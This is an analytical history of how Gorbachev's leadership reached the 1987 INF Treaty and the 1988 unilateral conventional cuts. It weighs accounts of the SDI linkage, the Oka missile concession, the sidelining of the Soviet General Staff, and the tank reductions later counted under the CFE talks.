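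A little over two weeks later, on 30 October, the Politburo discussed a softer position that would allow tests in the air and on ground ranges, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms by then. That seems too strong, because testing in space was the main thing Reagan wanted to keep and Gorbachev wanted to stop. In any case, Shultz refused to discuss what the ABM Treaty allowed when he met Shevardnadze in November, and the White House was by then caught up in the Iran–Contra scandal.

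Arbatov had told Nitze during the summit that the American proposal required "an exceptional level of trust." Reagan was asking Gorbachev to disarm first and trust that the shield would not help anyone attack him. Fear of nuclear war had helped bring both leaders to the table, but it also gave Gorbachev a reason to reject this proposal.

### Why the missiles in Europe were in the package

Linking SDI to long-range missiles made clear military sense, because an American shield would work better if the Soviet Union had fewer of them. But the SS-20s could reach almost none of the United States, so scrapping them would not have helped the shield. Gorbachev had included them in the package as a bargaining chip.

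Shortly before Reykjavik, Defense Minister Sokolov, KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov and several others signed a paper on negotiating positions. It recommended telling the Americans that the two sides could settle the issue of intermediate-range missiles "without connection to the problems of space and of strategic arms." Gorbachev's final instructions omitted that sentence. At the summit, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Defense Ministry accepted zero such missiles in Europe only as part of a package that included limits on SDI.

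After Reykjavik it was clear that Reagan would not trade SDI for an INF agreement. Gorbachev was getting nothing by linking the two, and would lose only his leverage if he stopped. This is the best argument for giving American firmness some credit, though that firmness only helped remove an obstacle that SDI itself had created.

### How Gorbachev untied it

Before Gorbachev dropped the condition on SDI, the scientists Velikhov and Sagdeev had been telling him that the program would not work. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) call Velikhov the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's arms control efforts in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*. Sagdeev is a co-author, so this is partly a tribute from a friend. The scientists' advice made it safer to drop the condition, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev acted in February 1987, because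 he had been hearing it for a year or more.

At the start of that month, a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger and the former secretary of state Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. Akhromeyev told them that he doubted the Geneva talks would achieve anything in Reagan's last two years, and that the Soviet Union would proceed only on the basis of the package. They answered that the package made progress impossible and urged him to take each issue separately, according to the National Security Archive.

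In mid-February Sakharov, two months out of exile, made the same case at the Moscow peace forum. He called SDI a "Maginot Line in space," after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, and argued that the Soviet Union should cut its missiles without waiting for an agreement on SDI. He recalled in *Of Arms and Reforms* that the Soviet press reported his criticism of SDI but left out his main points. The leadership had evidently not yet decided to abandon the package, or at least was not ready to let a former dissident announce it.

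von Hippel (2017) gives Sakharov much of the credit, since the Soviet leadership endorsed his view two weeks later. Gorbachev certainly knew what Sakharov thought, and underlined parts of the KGB's transcript of the conversation in Sakharov's apartment, according to a talk published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2000). But von Hippel had taken part in that conversation, and the timing is his main evidence. Westwick calls the story of Sakharov dispelling the fear of SDI a myth. Sakharov had not worked on nuclear weapons since 1968, and his argument left the fear of space-strike weapons untouched.

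The most important document was a long memorandum that Yakovlev sent Gorbachev on 25 February. It drew on the American visitors' remarks and contained what the National Security Archive considers the most powerful argument for untying the package. Yakovlev said that the necessary concessions would not affect Soviet security, though he did not argue that SDI was harmless. His main argument was that Gorbachev had to get negotiations moving soon if he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office, and that a separate INF agreement was the quickest way to do it. He pointed out that Iran–Contra had weakened Reagan, the Republican right was strong, and a presidential election was approaching.

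Yakovlev had another reason for haste. The Soviet Union was due to resume nuclear testing the next day. That would hurt its image in Europe, and a dramatic offer would limit the damage.

On 26 February the Politburo approved dropping the condition. Gromyko formally proposed it, though only four months earlier he had complained that the softer line on SDI tests was a serious concession. According to the National Security Archive, the leaders had probably settled the matter privately before the meeting. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze used Yakovlev's arguments. Every member who spoke was in favor, including Ligachev and Sokolov, who both disliked concessions. Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. Many officers thought he was giving in to Reagan, but at first none wanted to oppose him openly.

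Gorbachev's convictions best explain this decision, and the American political calendar explains its timing. American pressure mattered because Reagan had refused to bargain over SDI, but Yakovlev wanted to hurry because Reagan was losing power. That argument would have persuaded only a leader who already badly wanted a treaty, and wanted it with this particular president. Fear prompted by a crisis explains the decision poorly, since nothing frightening had happened that month and Yakovlev did not appeal to the danger of war. He did not make an economic argument either.

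### From Europe to the whole world

After Moscow dropped its Star Wars condition, two disputes remained about which missiles to ban. The terms discussed at Reykjavik would have let each side keep 100 intermediate-range warheads outside Europe. They would also have frozen, rather than banned, the shorter-range missiles, which only the Soviet Union had deployed.

Thatcher visited Moscow before Shultz arrived in April to discuss this. She told Gorbachev that Europeans felt threatened by the size of the Soviet forces and still remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Savranskaya and Blanton report that her explanation affected him and he kept bringing it up in the Politburo. He believed security had to be mutual, so Europeans' fear was a problem for him to solve, and this may have made him more willing to give up missiles that threatened only Soviet neighbors.

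On 14 April Shultz insisted that the United States must have the right to match the Soviet shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev asked why the United States should build new missiles when he was willing to destroy his. He offered to eliminate all intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide, and agreed to include the Oka over his generals' objections. Shultz had no instructions to accept this global "double zero" and does not seem to have grasped the offer. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the talk had been "good but empty" and did not mention his offer.

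NATO endorsed the elimination of shorter-range missiles on 12 June, after a heated debate among its leaders. On 9 July Gorbachev told the Politburo, as if it were a new position, that the Soviet Union would accept double zero worldwide. The government announced this two weeks later. He also called for a "third zero," the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from Europe.

The worldwide ban is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of the Pershing II produced the treaty. Moscow did fear the missile, and Podvig notes that Soviet engineers went to great lengths to make the city's missile defense able to intercept it. But a ban limited to Europe would already have removed the Pershings. By extending the ban to Asia, Gorbachev gave up missiles that his own experts had called necessary. The background paper for Reykjavik said that the Soviet Union needed about as many nuclear weapons in the East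 as the United States and its allies had there, and counted 486 SS-20 warheads toward that total.

American pressure is a better explanation here, because Washington had demanded a worldwide ban since 1981 and got it. A complete ban was also easier for both sides to verify, because an inspector who found one of these missiles would know at once that it was illegal.

### West Germany's Pershings

Moscow also wanted to eliminate West Germany's own Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. American officials maintained that a treaty between the superpowers could not cover an ally's weapons. The Pentagon worsened the dispute in June by proposing to convert Pershing IIs into a shorter-range model and give them to the West Germans.

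On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle its Pershings once the American and Soviet missiles were gone. Reagan later wrote that he had privately asked Kohl to do so. Moscow still suspected a trick, because Washington would not promise in writing to destroy the warheads. A White House memorandum of 5 September recommended keeping to the American principle while assuring the Soviets that no one would use the warheads in another form.

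Savranskaya and Blanton place Kohl's decision before Gorbachev's July statement to the Politburo, but according to the American documents, Kohl made it seven weeks after that statement, so it didn't cause Gorbachev to accept the double zero. Gorbachev may have expected the ban to put pressure on Bonn, since he told the Politburo that including shorter-range missiles would "deliver a blow" to the Pershings in West Germany. The Pershings were one of the few points on which the West had to concede, which counts against the idea that Moscow simply surrendered to American terms.

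### An offer of inspectors

In late March 1987 the Soviet government proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and Gorbachev repeated the offer to Shultz in April. American governments had complained for decades about Soviet secrecy, but the Reagan administration was not ready to give Soviet inspectors that much access to American bases and factories. The final treaty allowed less access than Moscow had proposed, but it was still unprecedented. Each country could inspect the other's declared missile sites at short notice, watch the destruction of missiles, and station inspectors outside a missile plant for years.

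Gorbachev's offer of unlimited inspection seems to have been sincere, though he probably enjoyed the Americans' discomfort with it. Bluffing in the belief that they would refuse would have been risky, since Reagan might have accepted, and Gorbachev later let inspectors into Soviet factories. Akhromeyev was still pressing the point in December, when he offered inspections to count the weapons on each bomber in a future START treaty, but Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

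Moscow's offer of more openness than Washington wanted supports the new thinking explanation more strongly than any other step toward the INF Treaty. Neither economic strain nor American pressure explains it. Fear of war might explain it in part, since inspections reduce the risk that one side will panic over what the other is hiding, but the Soviet leaders who had most feared war had also been the most secretive.

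### One more attempt

By mid-September Shultz and Shevardnadze had agreed on the INF Treaty in principle, but Gorbachev hesitated once more. When Shultz came to Moscow on 23 October to arrange the summit, Gorbachev pressed him to settle the main terms of START first and would not give a date. Five days later he wrote to Reagan and proposed the first ten days of December. He still wanted an agreement on long-range weapons in time for Reagan's visit to Moscow in 1988, so Yakovlev's reasoning still applied, and a quarrel over the summit would only have wasted time.

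In Washington in December 1987, Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States intended to deploy SDI. According to Westwick, Gorbachev answered that he thought it was a waste of money and wouldn't work, but that Reagan should go ahead if he wanted to. Despite this reply, he seems to have remained worried about it. He had written to Reagan in September about the danger of offensive weapons in space, and he raised it again in Moscow the following May. His government did not drop the link between SDI and long-range missiles until 1989.

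## How was the Soviet General Staff sidelined?

No Soviet officer was in the room when Gorbachev agreed in April 1987 to scrap the Oka missile. That would have been almost unthinkable under his predecessors, because the armed forces supplied most of the facts used in Soviet arms control decisions and wrote many of the proposals.

### How Moscow made arms control decisions

*The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov, 1995) describes the Soviet system for managing arms negotiations from the perspective of insiders who worked in it from 1969 until the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1969 a Politburo commission, the Big Five, began supervising the negotiations with Washington. Beneath it, an interagency working group known as "the Five", or the Little Five, prepared the details. The signers of a February 1988 report to Gorbachev indicate who took part at the top: Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the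 arms industry, who chaired the commission; the heads of the KGB, the Foreign Ministry and the Defense Ministry; and Dobrynin from the Central Committee's international department.

On paper, then, the military was one of several participants. CNA (2024), an American defense research organization, even calls the two bodies a model of cooperation between agencies. But it adds that the military's influence depends on how far it can monopolize information and keep civilians out, and before Gorbachev it could do both. Lambeth (1990) writes in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* that the Defense Ministry and the General Staff had almost exclusive control of doctrine and force requirements, and considerable control of negotiating positions. A diplomat who wanted to offer a cut had to ask the General Staff what the country could spare, and had little means of checking the answer. Scholars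 at the Academy of Sciences might have helped, but Brezhnev's Politburo shut them out for nearly two decades.

### Rival sources of advice

Gorbachev had never served in the armed forces and had few ties to senior officers. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) describes how he set about controlling them. He let Defense Minister Sokolov become only a candidate member of the Politburo, who could speak but not vote, although Sokolov's two predecessors had been full members. In July 1985 he met the military leadership in Minsk and reportedly told them that the party ran the army, that their budget would not grow in the 1986–90 plan, and that both sides would have to make concessions in arms talks. The CIA could not confirm these details, and some of its Soviet sources may have wanted Washington to hear them. But Gorbachev announced a halt to nuclear testing a few weeks after the meeting,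 and offered to halve long-range weapons that autumn.

Gorbachev also created other sources of technical advice. The Foreign Ministry acquired an arms control department, staffed partly by former officers. Dobrynin brought General Starodubov from the General Staff to run an arms control section in the international department, where Kornienko also went after leaving the Foreign Ministry. Scientists such as Velikhov and Sagdeev were already advising Gorbachev. None of these people could replace the General Staff, which still did the detailed planning, but Gorbachev no longer had to rely on it alone to judge what was possible.

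The new arrangement was only partly a civilian takeover, since Gorbachev broke the General Staff's monopoly in part by hiring its own people. Starodubov's superior at the General Staff supported his transfer because he thought it would improve coordination, and the CIA believed that Starodubov's sympathies stayed with the military.

The General Staff could still slow Gorbachev down. According to a source the CIA considered reliable, its opposition delayed the offer of a separate INF agreement in February 1987. Akhromeyev had spoken openly of the "military costs" of the testing moratorium, and in early 1986 he and a deputy defense minister argued in print that satellites and other remote means made inspectors unnecessary in most cases. Gorbachev overrode them on all three issues. These were ordinary defeats, since the officers had been able to make their case before he decided.

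Gorbachev increasingly made the important choices in small meetings, as he had with the abolition plan and the separate INF offer. Informal decision-making had sometimes suited the generals too, but it favored whoever chose the participants.

### The Oka

The Oka, which NATO called the SS-23, was a mobile missile that the Soviet army had recently deployed and was proud of. The treaty was to cover missiles with ranges of 500 kilometers and up. Soviet officers thought it should not cover the Oka, which had a declared range of 400 kilometers, but American officials believed the missile could fly more than 500.

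Gorbachev and Shevardnadze bypassed Akhromeyev and Sokolov when they conceded the Oka missile because both men opposed the concession, according to Savranskaya and Blanton. Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April 1987 to count the shorter-range missiles. The next day Shultz told Gorbachev that the United States would have to deploy a similar missile in Europe if the Soviet Union did not treat the Oka as having a range of over 500 kilometers. Gorbachev complained repeatedly that the Americans kept extracting concessions and did not treat his country as a great power. Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you," and Gorbachev then confirmed the concession.

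Besides wounded pride, the generals had a military argument for keeping the Oka. After the Pershing IIs arrived, the Soviet army put missiles of the Oka's general type into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024) cites an American intelligence judgment that this improved the Soviet ability to destroy the new NATO missiles before launch. The armed forces also upgraded a radar to detect a Pershing two or three minutes after firing, and built command systems that could survive an attack on the leadership. They therefore had a military answer to the Pershing without a treaty. But a treaty that removed the Pershings would also remove much of the need for that answer, which weakened the argument for keeping the Oka.

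Their argument about range was weaker still. On 16 October 1987 Zaikov's commission met to discuss the INF Treaty, and Akhromeyev presented an agenda item on whether to give the Americans the "factual" range of the Oka. The background paper, which Kataev kept, put the missile's real capability at up to 600 kilometers in a modified version, the Oka-U, and recommended that the Soviet side not mention this. It advised negotiators to stick to the tested figure of 400 kilometers and propose lowering the treaty's threshold to match. That would also have covered the American missile planned to replace the Lance, a short-range weapon in Europe.

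The Americans were therefore right that the design could go farther than Moscow admitted, though Soviet engineers had not tested it at those ranges. Only the developers and a few senior officers had known about the longer range. It isn't clear whether Gorbachev knew in April. If he didn't, military secrecy had deprived him of the best justification for his concession.

The agenda also shows that Akhromeyev was back at the commission only six months after Gorbachev made the concession without him, and was trying to get something in return for it.

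### Protest and surrender

Some officers called the concession treason. Sokolov, speaking in the Central Committee building, called it a "state crime" and compared it to Khrushchev's cuts in the navy and air force. Akhromeyev later wrote that it caused the first serious rift between the Defense Ministry and Shevardnadze. Whenever officers tried to reopen the matter that summer and fall, he said, their superiors threatened them with party discipline. Nearly every Soviet officer belonged to the party, so these threats put their careers at risk.

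According to Akhromeyev, the military gave in only a week before the Washington summit in December. His advisers recalled about six months of pressure, which would put the date in October, and the commission's papers from that month describe the concession as already made. Whichever date is right, some officials never signed. On 29 December, three weeks after the signing ceremony, party members in the General Staff's treaty department met to air their grievances. The February 1988 report to Gorbachev on this meeting was positive in tone but acknowledged poor communication between ministries and significant Soviet concessions.

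The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Okas, at considerable expense. Some Russian experts have claimed that the United States promised in exchange not to build the Lance replacement, but Chekov shows that Washington never believed it had made such a promise. In May 1989 Gorbachev complained to the new secretary of state, James Baker, that the Americans were still developing the missile, which had a planned range of 450 kilometers. Baker's assistant Rozanne Ridgway, who had taken part in the 1987 talks, answered that the two sides had not been discussing a Lance replacement. Two days later Shevardnadze threatened to stop destroying Okas.

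The generals had correctly warned that the concession would go unrewarded. The lack of a reward mattered less than they feared, because NATO postponed the new missile that month and Bush cancelled it in 1990. Chekov credits Gorbachev's troop cuts and the changes in Eastern Europe, and thinks they would have stopped the missile even if the Soviet Union had kept its Okas.

### A Cessna near Red Square

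On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a 19-year-old West German, flew a single-engine Cessna through hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed beside the Kremlin. Gorbachev and Defense Minister Sokolov were in East Berlin at a Warsaw Pact summit. Gorbachev flew home the next day, and on 30 May he called an emergency Politburo meeting, which fired Sokolov and the head of air defense, Marshal Alexander Koldunov, as Time's *Soviet Union Welcome to Moscow* reported. Sokolov was the first Soviet defense minister to be fired since Khrushchev dismissed Georgy Zhukov in 1957.

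The new minister, General Dmitry Yazov, had been promoted over twelve more senior commanders, according to Time's *Soviet Union Kremlin Prop Wash*. He had never served in the General Staff and knew little about arms control, so he was poorly placed to challenge Gorbachev on these matters. The purge continued through the air defense forces. In June the military newspaper Red Star disclosed that Marshal Anatoly Konstantinov, who commanded Moscow's air defenses, had been dismissed for putting himself above the party, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The chief of the General Staff had publicly defended the Soviet pilots who shot down the Korean airliner in 1983, but Red Star now described Moscow air defense officers as toadies and bootlickers.

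The Oka was probably one of several reasons Gorbachev fired Sokolov. Savranskaya and Blanton think Rust's flight gave Gorbachev an opening to remove opponents of the INF Treaty, and the timing fits, since Sokolov had denounced the Oka concession only weeks before. But Sokolov was 75, Western diplomats had been predicting his replacement for months, and the air defense forces really had failed. The CIA cites the historian Roy Medvedev, who heard from Soviet officials that Gorbachev was furious and wanted to speed up reform throughout the armed forces.

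Rust's landing cannot explain the concession, because Gorbachev had already made it, but the landing made it easier to keep. When Gorbachev finally told the Politburo in July that he would give up all the shorter-range missiles, he had a new defense minister who owed him the job. Yet he kept Akhromeyev as chief of the General Staff, though Akhromeyev had opposed the concession as firmly as the previous minister and understood it much better. Gorbachev would hardly have kept him if he had wanted to crush the General Staff.

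Yazov's loyalty was also limited. He accepted Gorbachev's phrase "reasonable sufficiency" but said it meant parity, the idea Gorbachev wanted to abandon. In August 1991, Yazov joined the coup against Gorbachev.

### Akhromeyev's consent

The General Staff was sidelined in the Oka decision, but not in much of the other policymaking. Akhromeyev had drafted the abolition plan and advised Gorbachev at Reykjavik. According to *Chronology of Events*, he also attended the Politburo's discussion of a new Warsaw Pact doctrine in May 1987, less than a month after the Oka talks.

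He defended the INF Treaty once Gorbachev had signed it. In an interview with Pravda, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Warn NATO Not to Boost Nuclear Forces*, he warned the West not to make up for the lost missiles with more aircraft and ships. He presented the summit's joint statement on the ABM Treaty as a Soviet success, saying "we managed" to get it, and conceded that the Warsaw Pact was stronger than NATO in conventional arms. Two months later he endorsed the treaty before the Soviet legislature. A serving marshal could not easily have done otherwise, so these statements are poor evidence of enthusiasm. But in the memoir he wrote after leaving the post, he still supported the treaty as a whole and condemned the inclusion of the Oka, as did General Chervov in his book.

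The officers had a good military reason for this position, since the treaty removed the Pershing IIs. CIA analysts also found that Gorbachev's proposals "generally accorded" with changes in military doctrine. Since the early 1980s, General Staff theorists, including Akhromeyev, had argued that because nobody could win a nuclear war, a long conventional war fought with precise modern weapons had become a realistic possibility. An army preparing for such a war could give up some of its nuclear missiles.

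Most of the officers who argued that nuclear forces had reached a stalemate wanted a bigger budget for expensive high-technology weapons. Gorbachev accepted their premise but used it to justify cuts. He could tell them that a modernized economy would eventually build better weapons, and some officers believed him. Akhromeyev wasn't sure, and reportedly worried that if arms factories turned to televisions and washing machines, the country would have "poorer tanks tomorrow."

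The overlap in doctrine explains why the General Staff accepted nuclear disarmament in principle, but it does not explain the terms. The CIA judged that Soviet proposals up to Reykjavik were well designed to protect military interests and had surely followed long consultation with the General Staff. Its analysts could not see the drafts in Kataev's papers, which show that Gorbachev went beyond his experts' advice at Reykjavik. Their study also appeared in October 1987, before the internal quarrel about the Oka had ended. The CIA was right about the direction of Soviet policy but underestimated how far Gorbachev had moved beyond his officers' positions.

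### Why did Akhromeyev retire?

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for NATO. The same day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that Akhromeyev was stepping down as chief of the General Staff. The spokesman blamed poor health and said Akhromeyev supported the cuts, according to the Deseret News (1988). Many Western observers, including Lambeth, assumed he had resigned in protest.

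Akhromeyev denied in several interviews that he had resigned over the troop cuts Gorbachev announced at the UN on 7 December 1988. He said he had asked to leave because he was 66 and the job took 14 or 15 hours a day. He called the cuts justified and said the General Staff had helped prepare them from the beginning. Harry Gelman, a RAND analyst, accepted that he had left for health reasons and noted that people had expected the retirement for some time. The change was officially dated 2 December, five days before the speech, so Akhromeyev was not reacting to the announcement.

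Akhromeyev had known about the planned cuts since the summer, though, and had argued against them in public. In Stockholm that September, he said that it was practically impossible to achieve mutual security through unilateral steps. A week before the speech, he was still warning in a Swedish newspaper that the West was trying to frighten Moscow into one-sided concessions. Lambeth therefore came to think that Akhromeyev lost the argument and would not stay to carry out a decision he opposed. In October 1989, Akhromeyev admitted on Soviet television that he had opposed the cuts.

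The admission proves that Akhromeyev disagreed with the troop cuts, but not that he retired because of them. He was 66, tired, and had just lost an important argument, so health and protest could both have contributed. If he resigned in protest, it is hard to explain why he then became Gorbachev's personal adviser. Poor health explains that move only a little better, because he remained very active. Most likely, he was ready to retire and the troop cuts determined when he did.

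Akhromeyev's successor as chief of staff was General Mikhail Moiseyev, a regional commander from the Far East who was little known in the West. He was 49, too young to have fought in the Second World War. Zamascikov (1990), in *Changes in the Soviet Military Leadership Since 1987*, saw the choice as a sign that the General Staff's authority was declining. By then Gorbachev had replaced 15 of the 17 members of the Defense Ministry's governing board. Lambeth thought that Akhromeyev had more access to Gorbachev as an adviser than as chief of staff. Akhromeyev kept his influence, but it now depended on Gorbachev's goodwill rather than on the General Staff.

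### Consent, exclusion or division?

The military's consent made nuclear disarmament respectable in Moscow. Gorbachev's critics in the Politburo would have had a much stronger case if the chief of the General Staff had not himself proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. The CIA thought the main danger to Gorbachev came from Politburo colleagues such as Gromyko and Ligachev, who might exploit the army's discontent, and that the officers themselves were unlikely to act.

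The General Staff's consent in principle would not have produced the INF Treaty of December 1987, and its exclusion mattered more to the final terms. The General Staff had wanted to keep some SS-20s in Europe, to negotiate intermediate-range missiles only as a package with strategic arms and missile defence, and to leave the shorter-range Oka missile out of the treaty. Gorbachev overruled it on the first two points and kept it out of the decision on the third.

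Division within the military explains less. Officers disagreed about economic reform, and younger ones probably welcomed the vacancies that the dismissals created. But on the Oka missile, the defense minister, the chief of the General Staff and his chief treaty expert all agreed, and they still lost because Soviet officers obeyed the party and Gorbachev could replace them in a weekend.

This quarrel does little to support the economic explanation, because it was about equality and consultation, and because destroying the missiles cost money. Gorbachev's convictions mattered more, since a general secretary who shared Sokolov's view of the Oka missile would have had the same power over the General Staff but no reason to use it.

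## Why did Moscow accept unequal cuts in conventional forces?

The missiles that Gorbachev gave up in 1987 were a small part of Soviet military power in Europe, most of which lay in the army and its tanks. NATO had been trying to negotiate cuts in that army since October 1973, when talks on "mutual and balanced force reductions" opened in Vienna. The talks closed in February 1989 without an agreement.

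### Fifteen years in Vienna

NATO wanted both alliances to come down to the same number of troops in Central Europe, so the Warsaw Pact, which had more, would have to cut more. The Pact wanted cuts of similar size, which would have preserved its lead. In 1978 it accepted a common ceiling in principle, but the two sides could not agree on how many troops it already had. The Pact had declared about 805,000 ground troops in the area, and NATO counted about 960,000. With a ceiling of 700,000, the Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count and 260,000 by NATO's. Neither side would give up its figure, and the Pact would not accept the inspections that might have resolved the dispute.

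Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, blames the talks' failure on senior leaders' lack of interest, a weak sense of threat, and proposals that would have done little about a surprise attack. Because the talks did not cover Soviet territory, a division that left East Germany could have stopped just inside the Soviet border. The scare of 1983 did not help the talks either. That December the Pact declined to set a date for the next round, and the negotiators did not meet again until March 1984.

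### What moved first

Moscow accepted inspections before it agreed to cut its tanks. In September 1986, 35 governments meeting in Stockholm agreed to announce large military exercises six weeks ahead and to accept up to three inspections a year, with no right of refusal. The agreement applied from the Atlantic to the Urals, so it opened the European part of the Soviet Union to inspectors. Akhromeyev, who had argued in print that year that inspectors were mostly unnecessary, went to Stockholm to announce the change in the Soviet position. The agreement gave the two alliances a way to check each other's numbers, though it did not remove any weapons.

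The cuts Moscow actually proposed were still equal for both sides. At Budapest in June 1986, the Warsaw Pact suggested that each alliance cut more than 500,000 troops by the early 1990s, which would have left the Pact's advantage intact.

Thatcher's visit at the end of March 1987 seems to have helped change this. *Gorbachev discusses De-Militarization* (Chernyaev, 1987) records that on 8 May Gorbachev reminded the Politburo of her complaint that Europeans were afraid of the Soviet Union. He said that anti-Soviet propaganda exploited this fear, but that the fear itself was widespread, and that Moscow should not be "stubborn" about keeping 27,000 tanks and almost 3.5 million soldiers. He also gave an economic reason, saying "We are stealing everything from the people," but he wanted to move slowly so that nobody would mistake the policy for a retreat.

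Three weeks later the Pact's leaders met in East Berlin and adopted a doctrine whose stated purpose was to prevent war. They also accepted that the side with more of a given type of weapon should cut more of it. On paper this was a large change from the older Soviet war plans, which Legro describes as relying on surprise and deep attacks to try to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons before NATO could use them. Those plans gave NATO a reason to disperse the weapons early in a crisis, and Soviet commanders a reason to attack before it did. An army designed to hold ground would have eased the pressure on both sides to act early.

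The generals were slow to put the defensive doctrine into practice. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's commander, argued after the INF Treaty that the danger of war in Europe would grow, and he proposed a buildup in response. Shakhnazarov, in *The Price of Freedom*, objected that Kulikov had given no costs and that his plan would clearly raise military spending just as talks on conventional cuts were approaching. According to Gelman's *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (1989), Moiseyev, who later headed the General Staff, acknowledged that many officers had "dragged their feet" on the doctrine.

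### The speech at the United Nations

Through the summer of 1988, Soviet leaders still expected to trade cuts with NATO. But in June Arbatov suggested to Gorbachev that a unilateral step, such as a large reduction in tanks, would impress European opinion and make quick progress with the next American president more likely. The *Notes of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1988) show that even Gromyko spoke in favor of unilateral reductions that month. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) dates the decisive shift away from this approach of trading cuts to late October, after Washington, busy with the election, had not responded to several Soviet initiatives.

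On 31 October Gorbachev planned the speech with Shevardnadze, Yakovlev, Dobrynin, Chernyaev and Valentin Falin, another party foreign policy official. No military officer attended. According to the National Security Archive's *Conference with advisers* (1988), Gorbachev wanted "Fulton in reverse," an answer to Winston Churchill's 1946 speech in Fulton, Missouri, about an iron curtain across Europe. He said foreigners would believe in new thinking only when they saw real steps.

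Gorbachev raised the plan with the Politburo on 3 November without giving figures. A week later Chernyaev advised him, in a memo published by the National Security Archive, to present the decision to the world as based on a report by the Defense Ministry and the General Staff. Savranskaya and Blanton say that the military had no part in the real decision. But Yazov told the Politburo in December that his ministry was working from a Defense Council decision of 9 November, and Akhromeyev claimed that the General Staff had helped from the start. Officers probably did much of the planning after politicians had agreed to the cuts in principle.

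In *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*, delivered on 7 December, Gorbachev (1988) announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years. They would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft in the European part of the Soviet Union and the allied countries. The forces in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 of those tanks. Six tank divisions there would leave and disband by 1991. Assault-landing and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly for attacking, would also leave.

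The CIA had not expected such large cuts. Its chief Soviet analyst, Douglas MacEachin, told senators the same day that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted them a week earlier. He had struggled to get people to consider even cuts of 50,000 to 60,000 troops. The cuts would still leave Moscow well ahead. By published figures, its advantage in tanks would fall from 2.5-to-1 to 2-to-1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed*.

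Over the next year the army largely did what Gorbachev had promised. In October 1989 the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* found the withdrawals consistent with his commitment. In an assessment published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, American analysts thought the reorganized Soviet divisions were much less able to mount a large attack, although the tank divisions kept "substantial offensive punch." Gelman was more worried about artillery, because Soviet statements on it were contradictory and the army might have been adding guns to make up for lost tanks.

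### What Gorbachev told the Politburo

The Politburo meeting of 3 November is the best-known evidence of motive. Gorbachev and Ryzhkov's warnings about perestroika and the five-year plan support the economic explanation. But Gorbachev also had a diplomatic reason, according to *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1988). The Soviet Union kept a powerful armored force in East Germany, with pontoon units for crossing rivers, and he asked how anyone living under that threat could believe that Soviet doctrine was defensive. He also worried that if the situation in Hungary became acute, "we won't be leaving voluntarily, we'll be driven out."

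This record comes from Chernyaev, who wanted the cuts, but the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988), a draft of the official record of the 27–28 December meeting, support the economic explanation at least as strongly. Gorbachev told his colleagues to keep the real situation secret even from the party. If they admitted that they could not plan economic and social policy without unilateral cuts, he said, they would have to explain why. He complained that planners had let military spending grow at twice the rate of national income. Ligachev, who disliked much of the reform program, said that the Soviet Union needed disarmament "most of all" because the military budget had kept the country from solving its economic problems.

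At the same meeting Gorbachev discussed the American view that Moscow was retreating because it had no choice. He conceded "some grain of realism in this, but only to a degree," and said that he and his colleagues had something different in mind, though they had also considered domestic needs. This was a flattering account of his own policy. His remarks about the budget deserve more weight because he wanted to hide them.

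The minutes also show the army resisting over details. Gorbachev had promised that the forces left in Eastern Europe would have an "unambiguously defensive" structure. Shevardnadze complained that the Defense Ministry had changed this to a "more" defensive posture and that it wanted to limit how much the public learned. Yazov replied that everyone in the armed forces understood the decision, and that the Americans did not reveal everything either. Shevardnadze's complaint is further evidence that the generals did not share Gorbachev's aims, even when they carried out his orders.

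Gorbachev was sometimes careless about the army's needs. In July 1989 he insisted on releasing 176,000 drafted students early. Yazov protested that this would leave Soviet forces abroad without crews for more than 700 tanks and 900 infantry fighting vehicles, according to Gelman.

### Counting tanks

By the time the new talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, the Warsaw Pact had published its own figures and admitted to having nearly twice as many tanks as NATO. Bush was still reviewing American policy toward Moscow, but this did not hold up the conventional talks. NATO proposed a limit of 20,000 tanks for each alliance, and by the end of May the Pact had accepted that number. The Pact had agreed in principle to much larger cuts than NATO's before any communist government in Eastern Europe fell.

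The final arithmetic starts from the holdings that governments declared in November 1990, which the Federation of American Scientists lists by alliance and country.

| Tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Soviet Union alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, November 1990 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,694 |
| Limit | 20,000 | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Required cut | 5,949 | 13,191 | 7,394 |
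| Share of declared tanks | 24% | 40% | 36% |

NATO had to cut 5,949 tanks, more than the 5,091 needed to reach 20,000, because its members chose national limits that added up to only 19,142. The Congressional Budget Office's lower figure of 3,615 left out the tanks NATO had inherited from East Germany.

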